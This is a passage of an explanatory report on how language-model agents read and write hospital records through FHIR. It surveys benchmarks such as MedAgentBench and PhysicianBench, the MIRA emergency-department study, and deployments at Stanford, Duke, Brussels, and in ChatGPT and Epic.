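MedGuard confirms that the data belongs to the right patient, fetches any missing pages and retries failed requests before the model sees the result. It clearly helped these two models but not the other two, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its small lead over the written checklist could be due to chance. Scores remained low with either MedGuard or the checklist, so a hospital running a small model needs both reliable tools and a model that can use them.

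### Results with newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released much stronger models since Lee and colleagues' study. The newer FHIR tests use different questions and scoring rules, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 50% and 77% on FHIR-AgentBench.

Some apparently simple lookups still produced low scores in mid-2026. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores for finding a patient's hospital number from a name and date of birth ranged from 7% for the older GPT-4o to 100% for Gemini. Scores for finding the most recent blood glucose ranged from 17% to 40%. The marking required an exact match, and the study suggests that the format of the answers affected the scores, so a model might have found the right glucose value and still failed.

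*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) separates finding the right records from understanding them. The researchers, who work at Oracle Health, a vendor of record systems, gave agents claims such as "the patient received this vaccine at the last completed visit". The agents had to decide whether the record supported the claim, refuted it, contained conflicting evidence or did not contain enough evidence, and cite the right resources. To test whether agents were reading the data, the researchers made several versions of each synthetic chart, for example by changing a vaccination's status from "completed" to "not-done".

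GPT-5.6 Luna met all the requirements in 41% of cases. One problem was that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", so a search for "completed" visits fails. Luna's score rose to 51% when the prompt included an explanation of this. In a second experiment, the same explanation raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 36% to 80%. It made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

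With the explanation, Luna found the right visit every time, but its accuracy on questions without enough evidence fell from 49% to 29%. Before, it had often failed to find the visit and answered "insufficient evidence", which happened to be correct. Once it found the visit, it had to interpret the records, and it often got them wrong. A model could likewise get FHIR-AgentBench's questions with empty answers right only because it failed to find the records.

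Longer chains of records were much harder. When Luna had to go from a visit to a report or prescription and then to a result or diagnosis, it met all the requirements in at most 13% of cases, even with the explanation.

The best results came from a test on the records of 74 MIMIC-IV patients, which the researchers had edited to create different versions. They told the models exactly what to search for and cite, and in half the runs they also explained how to interpret each status. This explanation raised Luna's score from 63% to 97% and Terra's from 63% to 99%. It also raised the number of cases in which the two models recognized missing evidence from one of 296 to all 296.

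This result shows that current models can follow a hospital's rules very reliably when given them in writing, but not that they can work out the rules themselves. Cuturrufo and colleagues say the result is not evidence that the models would do as well at other institutions. The questions covered only laboratory tests and procedures, and the researchers marked the answers by the same rules they had given the models.

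Incomplete rules can introduce errors. In another experiment, the researchers told the models which statuses made a test result usable but left out how to treat cancelled and preliminary results. When the record contained too little evidence, Luna wrongly reported that it supported the claim 15 times out of 32, compared with 3 out of 32 when it received an irrelevant note of the same length instead of the rules. A hospital should therefore test its instructions on charts with missing, cancelled and preliminary results as well as complete ones.

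## Can models carry out whole clinical tasks through a record system?

Looking up a result is often only the first part of a clinical task. Jane Doe's doctor might want someone to review her kidney function, lower her metformin dose, order another blood test, refer her to a kidney specialist and write a note explaining the plan. A model that does all this through FHIR has to write to the record as well as read it.

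Current models complete simple tasks, such as placing one order, about nine times out of ten. They do much worse on tasks with many steps that must all be right. In a test from May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 46% of such tasks, more than any other model tested. But a month later, *Nature* published a study in which an agent built on an older model diagnosed simulated emergency patients more accurately than physicians.

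### Simple tasks in MedAgentBench

MedAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a simulated record system with a FHIR interface. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, the system contains 785,000 records for 100 realistic patient profiles. Most tasks need a single step, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order.

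To place an order, a model sends a POST request that contains a new resource. An order for Jane Doe's repeat creatinine test might look like this:

```
POST [base]/ServiceRequest
{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "code": { "coding": [
    { "system": "LOINC", "code": "2160-0", "display": "Creatinine" } ] },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/p201" },
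  "occurrenceDateTime": "2026-03-23"
}
```

FHIR requires an order to have a status, intent and subject, so a server should reject an order that lacks one of them. A wrong code is more dangerous, because the server may accept the order and the laboratory will then run a different test.

Each model had one attempt at each task and at most eight rounds of interaction. *Medmarks* reports that the first success rates ranged from 4% to 70%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scoring highest.

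Scores are now much higher. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Their model, Cura 1T, scored 94.0%, ahead of Claude by about one task in 300.

Cura 1T is the open model Kimi-K2.6 with extra medical training. Before this training, Kimi-K2.6 scored 84.7%. It often chose the right clinical action but wrote a resource that the server rejected, for example because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. Chen and colleagues trained it on invented examples of correct orders for other patients, which raised its score to 94.3% in the first round. A version trained only for this kind of work reached 97.3%.

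These gains may be smaller in a hospital. Chen and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the training data, but they designed the training examples around the model's failures on the benchmark. All 300 tasks come from ten templates, so the training examples could closely resemble the test tasks.

### Specialist consultations in PhysicianBench

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on much longer tasks. Its 100 tasks are adapted from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. The tasks cover 21 specialties and take an average of 27 tool calls.

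Each task tells the model its role, the date, the patient and what it must deliver. The model works on a separate FHIR server that holds one patient's record. It has nine tools for searching, four for creating prescriptions, other orders, appointments and messages, and one for saving documents. The records come from real patients, but the researchers shifted dates, altered test values and rewrote the notes to protect privacy. They also mapped the data to standard codes such as LOINC, so the models had less trouble with local codes than they would at many hospitals.

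The tasks have 670 checkpoints, about seven each. A program checks whether the model created the right orders in the record. A language model grades the clinical reasoning and the written notes against a list of required points. For calculated values, such as a stroke risk score, a language model extracts the number from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks and their grading criteria.

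A task counts as complete only if the model passes every checkpoint. Three models have scores on both benchmarks:

| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |

Gemini scored highest of the three on the simple tasks and lowest on the long ones, so a hospital can't use a model's success with single orders to predict how it will handle a whole consultation.

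The all-or-nothing rule accounts for part of the drop. If a model passed each checkpoint 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would complete only about 49% of tasks with roughly seven checkpoints. To complete 95% of them, it would have to pass more than 99% of the checkpoints.

### One attempt and every attempt

Liu and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and reported three measures.

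| Measure | What it estimates | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | A single attempt succeeds | 46.3% | 31.7% |
| Pass@3 | At least one of three attempts succeeds | 57.4% | 41.5% |
| Pass^3 | All three attempts succeed | 28.0% | 18.0% |

Pass@3 is useful when someone can easily recognize a good result and discard the others, but pass^3 is more relevant to a hospital that wants an agent to succeed every time it does a task.

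Tang and Wang (2026), in *MedHarnessBench*, which reuses the PhysicianBench tasks, give this formula for pass@3:

```
p      = successful attempts at a task / 3
pass@3 = average over all tasks of 1 - (1 - p)^3
```

If a model succeeds once in three attempts, p is 1/3, and the formula gives an estimated 70% chance of at least one success in three new attempts. Liu and colleagues print a different formula, but their published scores fit this one.

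From the three scores, it is possible to work out how often GPT-5.5 completed each task:

| Successful attempts out of three | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Three | 28 |
| Two | 21 |
| One | 13 |
| None | 38 |

If every task had been equally difficult, with a 46% chance of success on each attempt, GPT-5.5 would have completed about 10 of the 100 tasks in all three attempts. It actually completed 28, so it could do some tasks fairly reliably and others not at all.

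A hospital could run the agent several times and ask a clinician to look more closely when the results differ. This might catch problems in the 34 tasks with mixed results. It would be less useful for the 38 tasks that GPT-5.5 never completed, since wrong attempts can produce the same result.

### Where the agents failed

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints by the skill each one tests.

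| Type of checkpoint | Share of failures, average of 12 models | Share of failures, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Creating orders and other actions | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Written documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Data retrieval | 12.4% | 10.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. The table alone can't establish this, because each type's share of the failures also depends on how many checkpoints of that type there are. In a sample task on their project page, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning and each of the other types has one. If the other tasks have a similar mix, reasoning would account for about half of the failures even if models passed every type of checkpoint at the same rate. The pass rate for each type would be better evidence.

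In a closer comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both rarely reached the wrong conclusion. In most of their reasoning failures, they had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Some of these omissions could be dangerous, while others might matter little to a specialist reading the answer.

When the two models failed to carry out an action, they had usually described it in the note but never created it in the record. For Jane Doe, the note would include "repeat creatinine in one week", but nobody would have ordered the test. A clinician who reads only the note could easily assume that the order exists. Software could catch many of these cases by comparing the orders in the note with the resources the agent created.

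GPT-5.5's answers also matched the records more closely. Claude Opus 4.6 described one patient as not taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 made an average of 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues think its more thorough searching helped. But Kimi-K2.6 also averaged 42 calls and completed only 17% of tasks.

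In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 made several errors together. A 69-year-old woman takes hydrocortisone because her adrenal glands make too little cortisol. She reports fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat, and asks whether her dose is high enough. Her condition is secondary, meaning the glands work but don't get the usual hormonal signal to make cortisol. They still make aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt and blood pressure.

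The agent fetched the patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, including an aldosterone level of 37 ng/dL, which is not low. From her high level of the hormone renin, it concluded that the adrenal glands themselves had failed, and it recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. She did not need this drug, and it could have raised her blood pressure, which had already reached 164/86.

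The agent also wrote that she needed an urgent referral to a cardiologist, but it never created the referral. It passed two of the six checkpoints.

In this attempt, the agent fetched the diagnosis but left it out of its answer, so it failed the retrieval checkpoint. The categories can also mislead because failed retrieval can hide errors in interpretation, as Cuturrufo and colleagues found with simpler questions. Better search tools might therefore expose reasoning errors that the current figures miss.

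### Newer models and added checks

Tang and Wang ran eight models, including some released after the original study, on the same 100 tasks. They tested each model with the benchmark's own software and with MedHarness, which adds healthcare-specific support. It helps the agent gather evidence and recover from errors, tracks its progress and checks its actions.

The table shows five of the models. The middle columns give pass@3, and the last gives the average score for intermediate steps without MedHarness.

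| Model | Pass@3 without MedHarness | Pass@3 with MedHarness | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 45% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 36% | 78% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20% | 19% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 22% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 2% | 15% | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on intermediate steps but completed far fewer whole tasks. Its mistakes must have been spread over more tasks, so that an otherwise good attempt often failed because of one or two missed checkpoints.

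MedHarness improved pass@3 for seven of the eight models, usually by only a few points. It helped Kimi K2.7 Code most, perhaps because that model had so much trouble using the tools without support.

In a separate comparison on 20 of the tasks, MedHarness raised GPT-5.5's pass@3 from 31% to 72%. Its seven-point gain on all 100 tasks is a better guide to its effect. Among the general-purpose agent software tested on the same 20 tasks, NeMo Guardrails raised pass@3 to 43%, while Claude Code lowered it to 28% and the OpenAI Agents SDK lowered it to 25%.

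GPT-5.5 scored only 0.50 out of 1 for verification with MedHarness and 0.46 without it. Verification includes confirming that the record changed as intended after an important action. An agent that skips this check may not notice that an order is missing.

The setup also affected the scores. GPT-5.5's pass@3 was 38% in Tang and Wang's test without MedHarness, but 57% in the original study. Tang and Wang limited the model's output to 16,000 tokens per turn, which might explain part of the difference. The gap is larger than most of the gains from MedHarness, so comparing scores within each study is safer than comparing them between studies.

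The models that both studies tested failed at least one checkpoint in most attempts at these long tasks. Neither study includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

### Learning from earlier tasks

The written rules that Yang and colleagues' software added to the prompt are a form of memory, which carries lessons from earlier tasks into new ones. Without one, an agent that learns that a hospital's server requires a certain field in every order may have to learn it again the next day.

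In *FHIR-AgentEval*, Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested memory by comparing five versions of an agent on 43 tasks that involved managing appointments and genetic tests. The versions differed in whether they had a memory and whether they could look up the FHIR specification. A program checked both the agent's answer and the state of the FHIR server after each task.

Memory consistently raised the success rate. Agents with a memory were less likely to choose the wrong tool or confuse resource types. On tasks not used to build the memory, the best version improved success by 9.1% over the basic agent. There were only 43 tasks in total, so this could amount to a few extra successes.

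*Medmarks* describes a similar effect in MedAgentBench's second version, whose developers reported that giving GPT-4.1 a memory raised its success rate from 91% to 98%. *GRASP* (2026), a study of how agents can learn reusable skills, explains that this version adds multi-step decisions, safety rules and orders that have to match each other.

Memory seems best suited to preventing repeated technical mistakes, such as a missing field. It would probably help less with the omissions in PhysicianBench, where the important dose or warning depends on the patient. A model that stores a wrong lesson could also repeat the same error in many charts.

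### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called MIRA on emergency patients. MIRA uses GPT-4o, with o1-preview to plan its next steps. Both are OpenAI models from 2024.

The researchers built 574 cases from MIMIC-IV records. Each patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blood clot in the lung, or pancreatic cancer. Another language model played the patient, using the history in the hospital's notes.

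MIRA starts with the patient's main symptom. It can ask questions and use 11 tools to request examinations, blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and admit the patient. Test results come from the patient's real hospital visit and arrive as FHIR resources.

The software limits MIRA to valid codes for many of its requests. For a blood test, it has to choose from 246 LOINC codes. It can still order the wrong test, but it can't invent a code. This removes one cause of the rejected orders that Chen and colleagues saw in MedAgentBench.

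Four board-certified physicians worked on 311 of the same cases. They chatted with the same simulated patient and had the same types of test available.

| | MIRA | Board-certified physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% |
| Recorded blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% |
| Recorded procedures requested | 53.5% | 38.3% |

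A second group of four residents and two board-certified physicians correctly diagnosed 71.1% of cases. Across all 574 cases, MIRA identified 98.6% of appendicitis cases but only 72.4% of pneumonia cases.

MIRA typically ordered seven more of the recorded blood tests per patient than the board-certified physicians did. The physicians requested slightly more scans. The comparison of procedures leaves out patients whom MIRA or the physicians misdiagnosed, so it doesn't show what treatment followed a wrong diagnosis.

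### Prescriptions and admissions

A physician reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts, unsafe opioid prescriptions or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. Three patients had overlapping or repeated drug orders. The physician considered these clinically reasonable, although the instructions could have been clearer.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Even with no serious interactions in 56 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The reviewer could also rate a prescription "likely safe" when the record showed no sign of a problem, which is weaker than confirming that it was safe.

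The 56 patients had 468 prescriptions between them, including drugs they already took at home. These were the errors in the main fields:

| Field | Prescriptions with an error |
|---|---|
| Route, such as by mouth or by injection | 15 |
| Numeric dose | 11 |
| Unit of the dose | 8 |
| Frequency | 4 |

At least 97% of the entries in each field were correct. But a prescription is correct only if every field is, and the per-field counts don't show how many prescriptions had no errors.

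In another experiment, a modified version of MIRA decided whether to admit 80 patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. It admitted all 38 who needed a hospital bed, but also nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Six of those nine had a blood clot. This is the safer kind of mistake, although unnecessary admissions also have costs and risks. The researchers created the 80 cases by adding invented details to the records of only 20 real patients, so the cases were less varied than 80 real patients would have been.

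Ferber and colleagues also tested whether changes to the simulated patient affected MIRA's diagnoses. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points when the patient was very anxious and by 10 points when they changed the patient's sex. The 10-point drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing six changes. They describe MIRA's performance as stable, but with 80 patients per change, the study could easily have missed a real difference between groups.

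### Was the comparison with physicians fair?

The physicians' working conditions differed from normal practice in several ways. They typed questions to a simulated patient and could not see how ill the patient looked. The interface was also new to them. The researchers designed it to resemble commercial record systems but left out the usual panels for ordering a group of blood tests together.

The missing panels may partly explain why the physicians requested so few blood tests. A doctor who normally orders a standard set with one click had to select each test separately, which could have made it easier to miss a useful result. The largest difference in diagnostic accuracy was for pancreatitis, which usually requires a specific enzyme test. MIRA diagnosed 95.2% of these patients correctly, compared with 78.6% for the board-certified physicians.

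Each of the four physicians saw a different quarter of the cases, about 78 patients, so the comparison depends heavily on their individual abilities. They all worked at a German university hospital, while the patients came from Boston. The study does not show how the physicians would have done in their own emergency department with their usual software.

The choice of cases may also have made diagnosis easier for everyone. Ferber and colleagues left out patients admitted with a completely different suspected diagnosis. They also removed cases that lacked essential information, such as a chest scan for suspected pneumonia. A real emergency department has to deal with these patients and people with any of hundreds of other conditions.

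Finally, GPT-4o may have seen some of the MIMIC-IV records during training. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely because researchers have to register to use the dataset, but they can't rule it out. They suggest treating MIRA's results as a possible upper limit on how well it would do with other patients.

### Why the two studies give different impressions

MIRA's 87.8% looks far better than GPT-5.5's 46.3% on PhysicianBench, even though GPT-5.5 is the newer model. The studies differ in almost everything that affects the score:

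| | PhysicianBench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A specialist's task and an existing record | A new patient's main symptom |
| Range of problems | 21 specialties | Eight diagnoses |
| Main measure | Every checkpoint in the task | The final diagnosis |
| Standard for success | Points based on a specialist's answer | The diagnosis in the hospital record |
| Physicians' score | None | 78.1% on the same cases |

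MIRA's main score depends on a single answer, the diagnosis, so it can get full marks for identifying appendicitis even if it omits a blood test or chooses the wrong route for a drug. In PhysicianBench, one such omission can mean failing the whole task. If Ferber and colleagues had required every test, procedure and prescription to be right, both MIRA and the physicians would have scored much lower.

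The results are closer together when models get partial credit. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% for intermediate steps in Tang and Wang's test, although it often failed to complete the whole task. Partial credit measures something different from diagnostic accuracy, but the models in PhysicianBench did a lot of useful work that the main score doesn't count.

The 46% figure is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues based the tasks on specialists' answers but did not ask other specialists to complete them under the same rules. A capable doctor might also leave out a required point or choose a reasonable plan that the marking criteria don't cover. The agents often fell short of the standard, but this result doesn't show that they did worse than doctors would have.

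MIRA was compared directly with doctors, but on a narrower task. Most of its information comes from the simulated patient and from tests within the first 24 hours. It doesn't have to search through years of outpatient notes or decide which of a patient's many conditions matters most. Its results are more relevant to a first emergency assessment than to a specialist's review of a complicated chart.

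Real work can combine both kinds of difficulty. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a test in which a model must interpret a doctor's vague request, search a FHIR record and talk to a patient whose answers may be unclear. Even the strongest models were far from reliable and had particular trouble with interaction and coordination.

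## Which hospitals have connected models to their records, and with what results?

Some hospitals now let clinicians use a language model to ask questions about live patient records during ordinary work. Stanford, Duke and a university hospital in Brussels built their own systems. Epic, the leading American vendor of record systems, has added models to its software, and hospitals have been able to connect Epic to ChatGPT since September 2026. In a randomized trial of Duke's system, staff finished chart-review tasks 38% faster without a loss of quality. None of the published evaluations below measured whether patients did better.

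| System | How the record reaches the model | What it produces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, Stanford | Software loads the selected record, mostly as FHIR | Answers, summaries, lists of patients to review | Use and error counts |
| Scout, Duke | An agent searches FHIR data | Answers with citations | Randomized trial and pilot |
| Saint-Luc's assistant, Brussels | Software adds a fixed packet and selected documents | Answers and draft notes | Use and user ratings |
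| ChatGPT for Healthcare | FHIR requests under the clinician's own Epic login | Answers; it cannot write to the record | The company's safety ratings |
| Epic's built-in tools | Inside Epic | Summaries, draft notes and replies, queued orders | Company figures |

### Stanford's ChatEHR

Stanford HAI describes ChatEHR as a chat window inside Epic. A clinician opens it in a patient's chart, chooses a date range and the types of data, and asks a question. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software then assembles the selected record and puts it in the model's prompt. If the record is too long for the context window, the software splits it, sends the parts to the model in parallel and combines the replies.

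Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. Over the next three months, 1,075 people completed the training and became users, and they logged 23,000 sessions. About 100 people use it on a given day and ask around three questions each. Most answers arrive in under 20 seconds, but those that draw on long records can take 50. For the most complex patients, assembling the FHIR data takes more than 95% of the time, so a faster model would barely shorten the wait.

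Summaries are the most common request. Shah and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare 719 summaries with the patients' records. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5). Half of the summaries had at most one error of either kind. In an earlier sample, the errors were mostly about the order of events, numbers, who had done what, and the purpose of a care plan.

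The output was much more useful for some tasks than for others. In two small pilots, two-thirds of the summaries for ear, nose and throat appointments were usable, compared with one-eighth of the draft shift summaries for nurses.

Stanford also runs seven automations, which apply a fixed prompt to many records. One screens for inpatients who may be suited to hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was 81% positive, and 20% of the patients they confirmed as suitable were later referred. Another identifies patients who could move to a unit for less serious cases. It saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day, or roughly four hours of work.

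The claims about time saved in the chat window are weaker. Shah and colleagues assume that each question saves 10 minutes of searching. At 300 questions a day and $120 an hour, that comes to $2.2 million a year, while running the models costs about $20,000. VentureBeat reported that Michael Pfeffer, Stanford's chief information and digital officer, told a conference that emergency physicians had spent 40% less time reviewing charts during handoffs. But the published evaluation, which Pfeffer co-wrote, relies on the assumed 10 minutes.

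Stanford's estimate of $6 million in first-year savings also counts extra revenue as savings. The main financial benefit of the transfer automation is at least $2.4 million a year in revenue from freed beds.

The evidence of better care is anecdotal. In one case, almost 70 laboratory stains of a lymph node biopsy had not identified a patient's cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from outside Stanford, which prompted a specialist review and led to a definite answer. Shah and colleagues say the value of such a case is nearly impossible to quantify. A full assessment would also have to count the times a wrong summary misled someone.

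### A randomized trial at Duke

Scout, a web application at Duke Health, works more like the agents in the benchmarks. The model plans a search, uses tools to find relevant notes, test results and medications, and links each claim in its answer to the source.

Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout with 20 clinicians and other staff in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Senior physicians in seven specialties wrote realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion by a group of specialists, and each chose 10 charts they knew. Every participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the record system alone, in random order. Participants had instructions to verify their work when they used Scout, so the timings should include checking.

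The average time fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31% to 44%). Participants also reported less mental effort. The senior physicians then scored the results from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing who had used Scout. On all three measures, the trial ruled out an average drop of more than half a point, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

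The trial is good evidence that a search tool can save time on real charts. But five of the seven specialties had only two participants each, and the trial could not measure effects on treatment because the tasks were exercises. The tool saved 3.6 minutes per task, much less than the 10 minutes per question that Stanford assumes. At 3.6 minutes, Stanford's $2.2 million estimate would fall to about $800,000, although Duke's tasks and Stanford's questions are not equivalent.

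Gao and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1, to check Scout's output for errors. People reviewed every claim for five of the patients and found that the chart supported most of the statements GPT-4.1 had flagged. Stanford used a similar method, so its error counts may be too high. The method also looks only for wrong statements, so a summary that left out a drug allergy could still get a perfect score.

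In a separate pilot in late 2025, more than 200 people at Duke used Scout over 6,600 times in three months. This shows that staff found uses for it, but the pilot had no comparison group for measuring time saved.

### An on-site model in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, on its own server so that patient data doesn't leave the hospital. The server cost $400,000, but Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel estimate in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that a smaller model could do the same job on hardware costing under $50,000.

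The assistant opens inside Epic through SMART on FHIR. Every prompt includes the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunizations. The software adds up to 20 documents from the chart, within a limit of 50,000 characters, and can fetch recent letters and scan reports from other Brussels hospitals. The model itself uses tool calls to search medical literature.

In a one-month pilot, 18 of 28 physicians used the assistant daily and five stopped using it. After the hospital made it available to all staff, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it between May and October 2025, and about half of them used it at least once a week. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time saved or clinical outcomes because doing so would have required a controlled study.

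Users in the pilot rated only 47 answers, 25 of them positively. The most common reason they gave for a negative rating was missing information. In one case, the hospital's FHIR server had not indexed pathology results correctly, so the assistant left them out. Agents in the FHIR benchmarks missed data in much the same way.

Users reported only one hallucination, a statement that a patient's doctors were considering palliative care. The physician said this was true, but nobody had written it down yet.

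### ChatGPT connected to Epic

OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced ChatGPT's connection to Epic on 1 September. For example, a clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT answers with pointers to the relevant parts of the chart. Some hospitals can also place ChatGPT inside Epic's screens.

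OpenAI's help page *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes how a hospital connects ChatGPT to its records. The hospital's Epic team enables OpenAI's app, an administrator enters the address of the hospital's FHIR server, and each clinician signs in with their own Epic account. ChatGPT can then read notes, medications, conditions, visits and laboratory results, but only in charts the clinician is already allowed to open.

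The connection is read-only. ChatGPT could find Jane Doe's creatinine and her metformin dose, but her doctor would have to use Epic to change the dose and order the repeat test. The connection is available to organizations, not to clinicians with individual accounts.

OpenAI lists seven launch partners, including HCA Healthcare, Boston Children's Hospital and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, but does not say which have connected their records. UCSF Health is a pilot partner for the connection, and its staff are still testing the system. Its chief executive, Suresh Gunasekaran, describes time savings only as a potential benefit.

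The available results come from OpenAI. Physicians rated ChatGPT's answers for 27 clinical uses, such as pre-visit reviews and handoff summaries, and judged the answers safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, all but about 40. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the lowest score was 97.9%, for reviews of medication history and safety, a category that would include Jane Doe's metformin question. If clinicians asked 300 questions a day, as they do at Stanford, a 99.1% safety rate would mean about three answers a day that physicians would not consider safe.

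OpenAI did not report time saved, effects on patients, or how often ChatGPT missed something in the chart, which can happen even when an answer is safe. Its published accuracy ratings were "good" or better for over 93% of answers. But those answers were to questions about public sources, such as drug labels and Medicare coverage rules, so the ratings don't measure how accurately ChatGPT reads a patient's record.

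Epic pointed out in a post on X that the connection uses freely available FHIR interfaces. Other developers can therefore connect the same way, but they will also face the usual problems with FHIR data, such as local codes and empty search results.

### Epic's built-in tools

Epic sells its AI tools under three names. According to MedCity News (2026), Art helps clinicians write notes and code them for billing, Penny does billing work, and Emmie helps patients with tasks such as scheduling. Epic says that Art also sorts patients' messages and drafts replies, which nurses review, edit and send. Shah and colleagues add that Epic's tools can summarize notes and queue orders based on a conversation with a patient.

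When Epic announced its note-taking tool, it planned to have Microsoft's Dragon software transcribe the conversation and Epic's tool write the note, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM*.

Epic's newest tool for clinicians, Ergo Visit, gathers information from the record and elsewhere and guides a doctor through an outpatient appointment. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it, and five physicians elsewhere are piloting it (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). Epic is also considering using agents for routine visits to reduce appointment delays (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*).

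More than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI, according to company figures in HIT Consultant (2026). That figure includes billing and patient tools, so it doesn't show how many clinicians use a model to search charts. Shah and colleagues, who built a competing system, complain that Epic divides its tools by task and role, so that a pathologist about to examine a tissue sample, for example, could not use a summary designed for outpatient doctors.

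Hospitals can fill some of these gaps with Agent Factory, which lets staff build their own agents without writing code. Early adopters already use it, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* reports that autonomous agents at Advocate Health prepare charts for hospital pharmacists and for infusion treatments. At ECU Health, which has nine hospitals, Epic says summaries of each patient's stay save case managers about 20 hours a week.

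If the 20 hours cover all nine hospitals, the saving is only a little over two hours per hospital per week. It is also not entirely clear which tool saved the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* gives the same figure, also from Epic, for an ECU agent that summarizes requests to transfer patients. Both claims may be true, but they are company estimates, not controlled comparisons like Duke's.

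### Connecting other software to Epic's agents

On 21 October 2026, Epic introduced Connectors, which let its agents find information and do tasks in other companies' applications. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that they will work with Epic's agents Art, Penny and Emmie, and with agents that hospitals build. Developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors from March 2027.

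Google's Gemini for healthcare can get current prescription prices from GoodRx over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to *GoodRx Launches MCP Integration with Google Cloud Gemini for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026). With a similar connector, an Epic agent could compare the prices of alternatives to Jane Doe's metformin.

Connectors let Epic's agents reach outside applications. Epic also plans to offer connections in the other direction, so that outside agents can work in Epic. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with other developers, announced this on 18 November at HLTH 2026, a health technology conference in Las Vegas. According to *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026), she said Epic would build incoming MCP connections at the same time as outgoing ones, but did not give a release month or specify what outside agents would be able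 to do.

### The dispute over access

The missing list of functions was central to the debate that followed. "MCP is just an API," said Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health, meaning it is one more interface for programs to exchange requests. If Epic doesn't provide a function for a task, an agent can't do that task over MCP either.

The moderator, a reporter for the news site STAT, also raised complaints from developers and hospitals that had struggled to get access or help from Epic. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that Epic provides the technology, but patients and health systems choose the applications. "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application," he said. Papajani said that developers can use Epic's public resources without the company's approval, and that it is hard to respond to anonymous complaints without details.

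Epic counts more than 3,700 connected apps, publishes specifications for over 800 free interfaces, and provides a test system for developers. Keeler acknowledged that Epic had improved its developer support program, but said some developers still worried about the intellectual property terms in its agreement.

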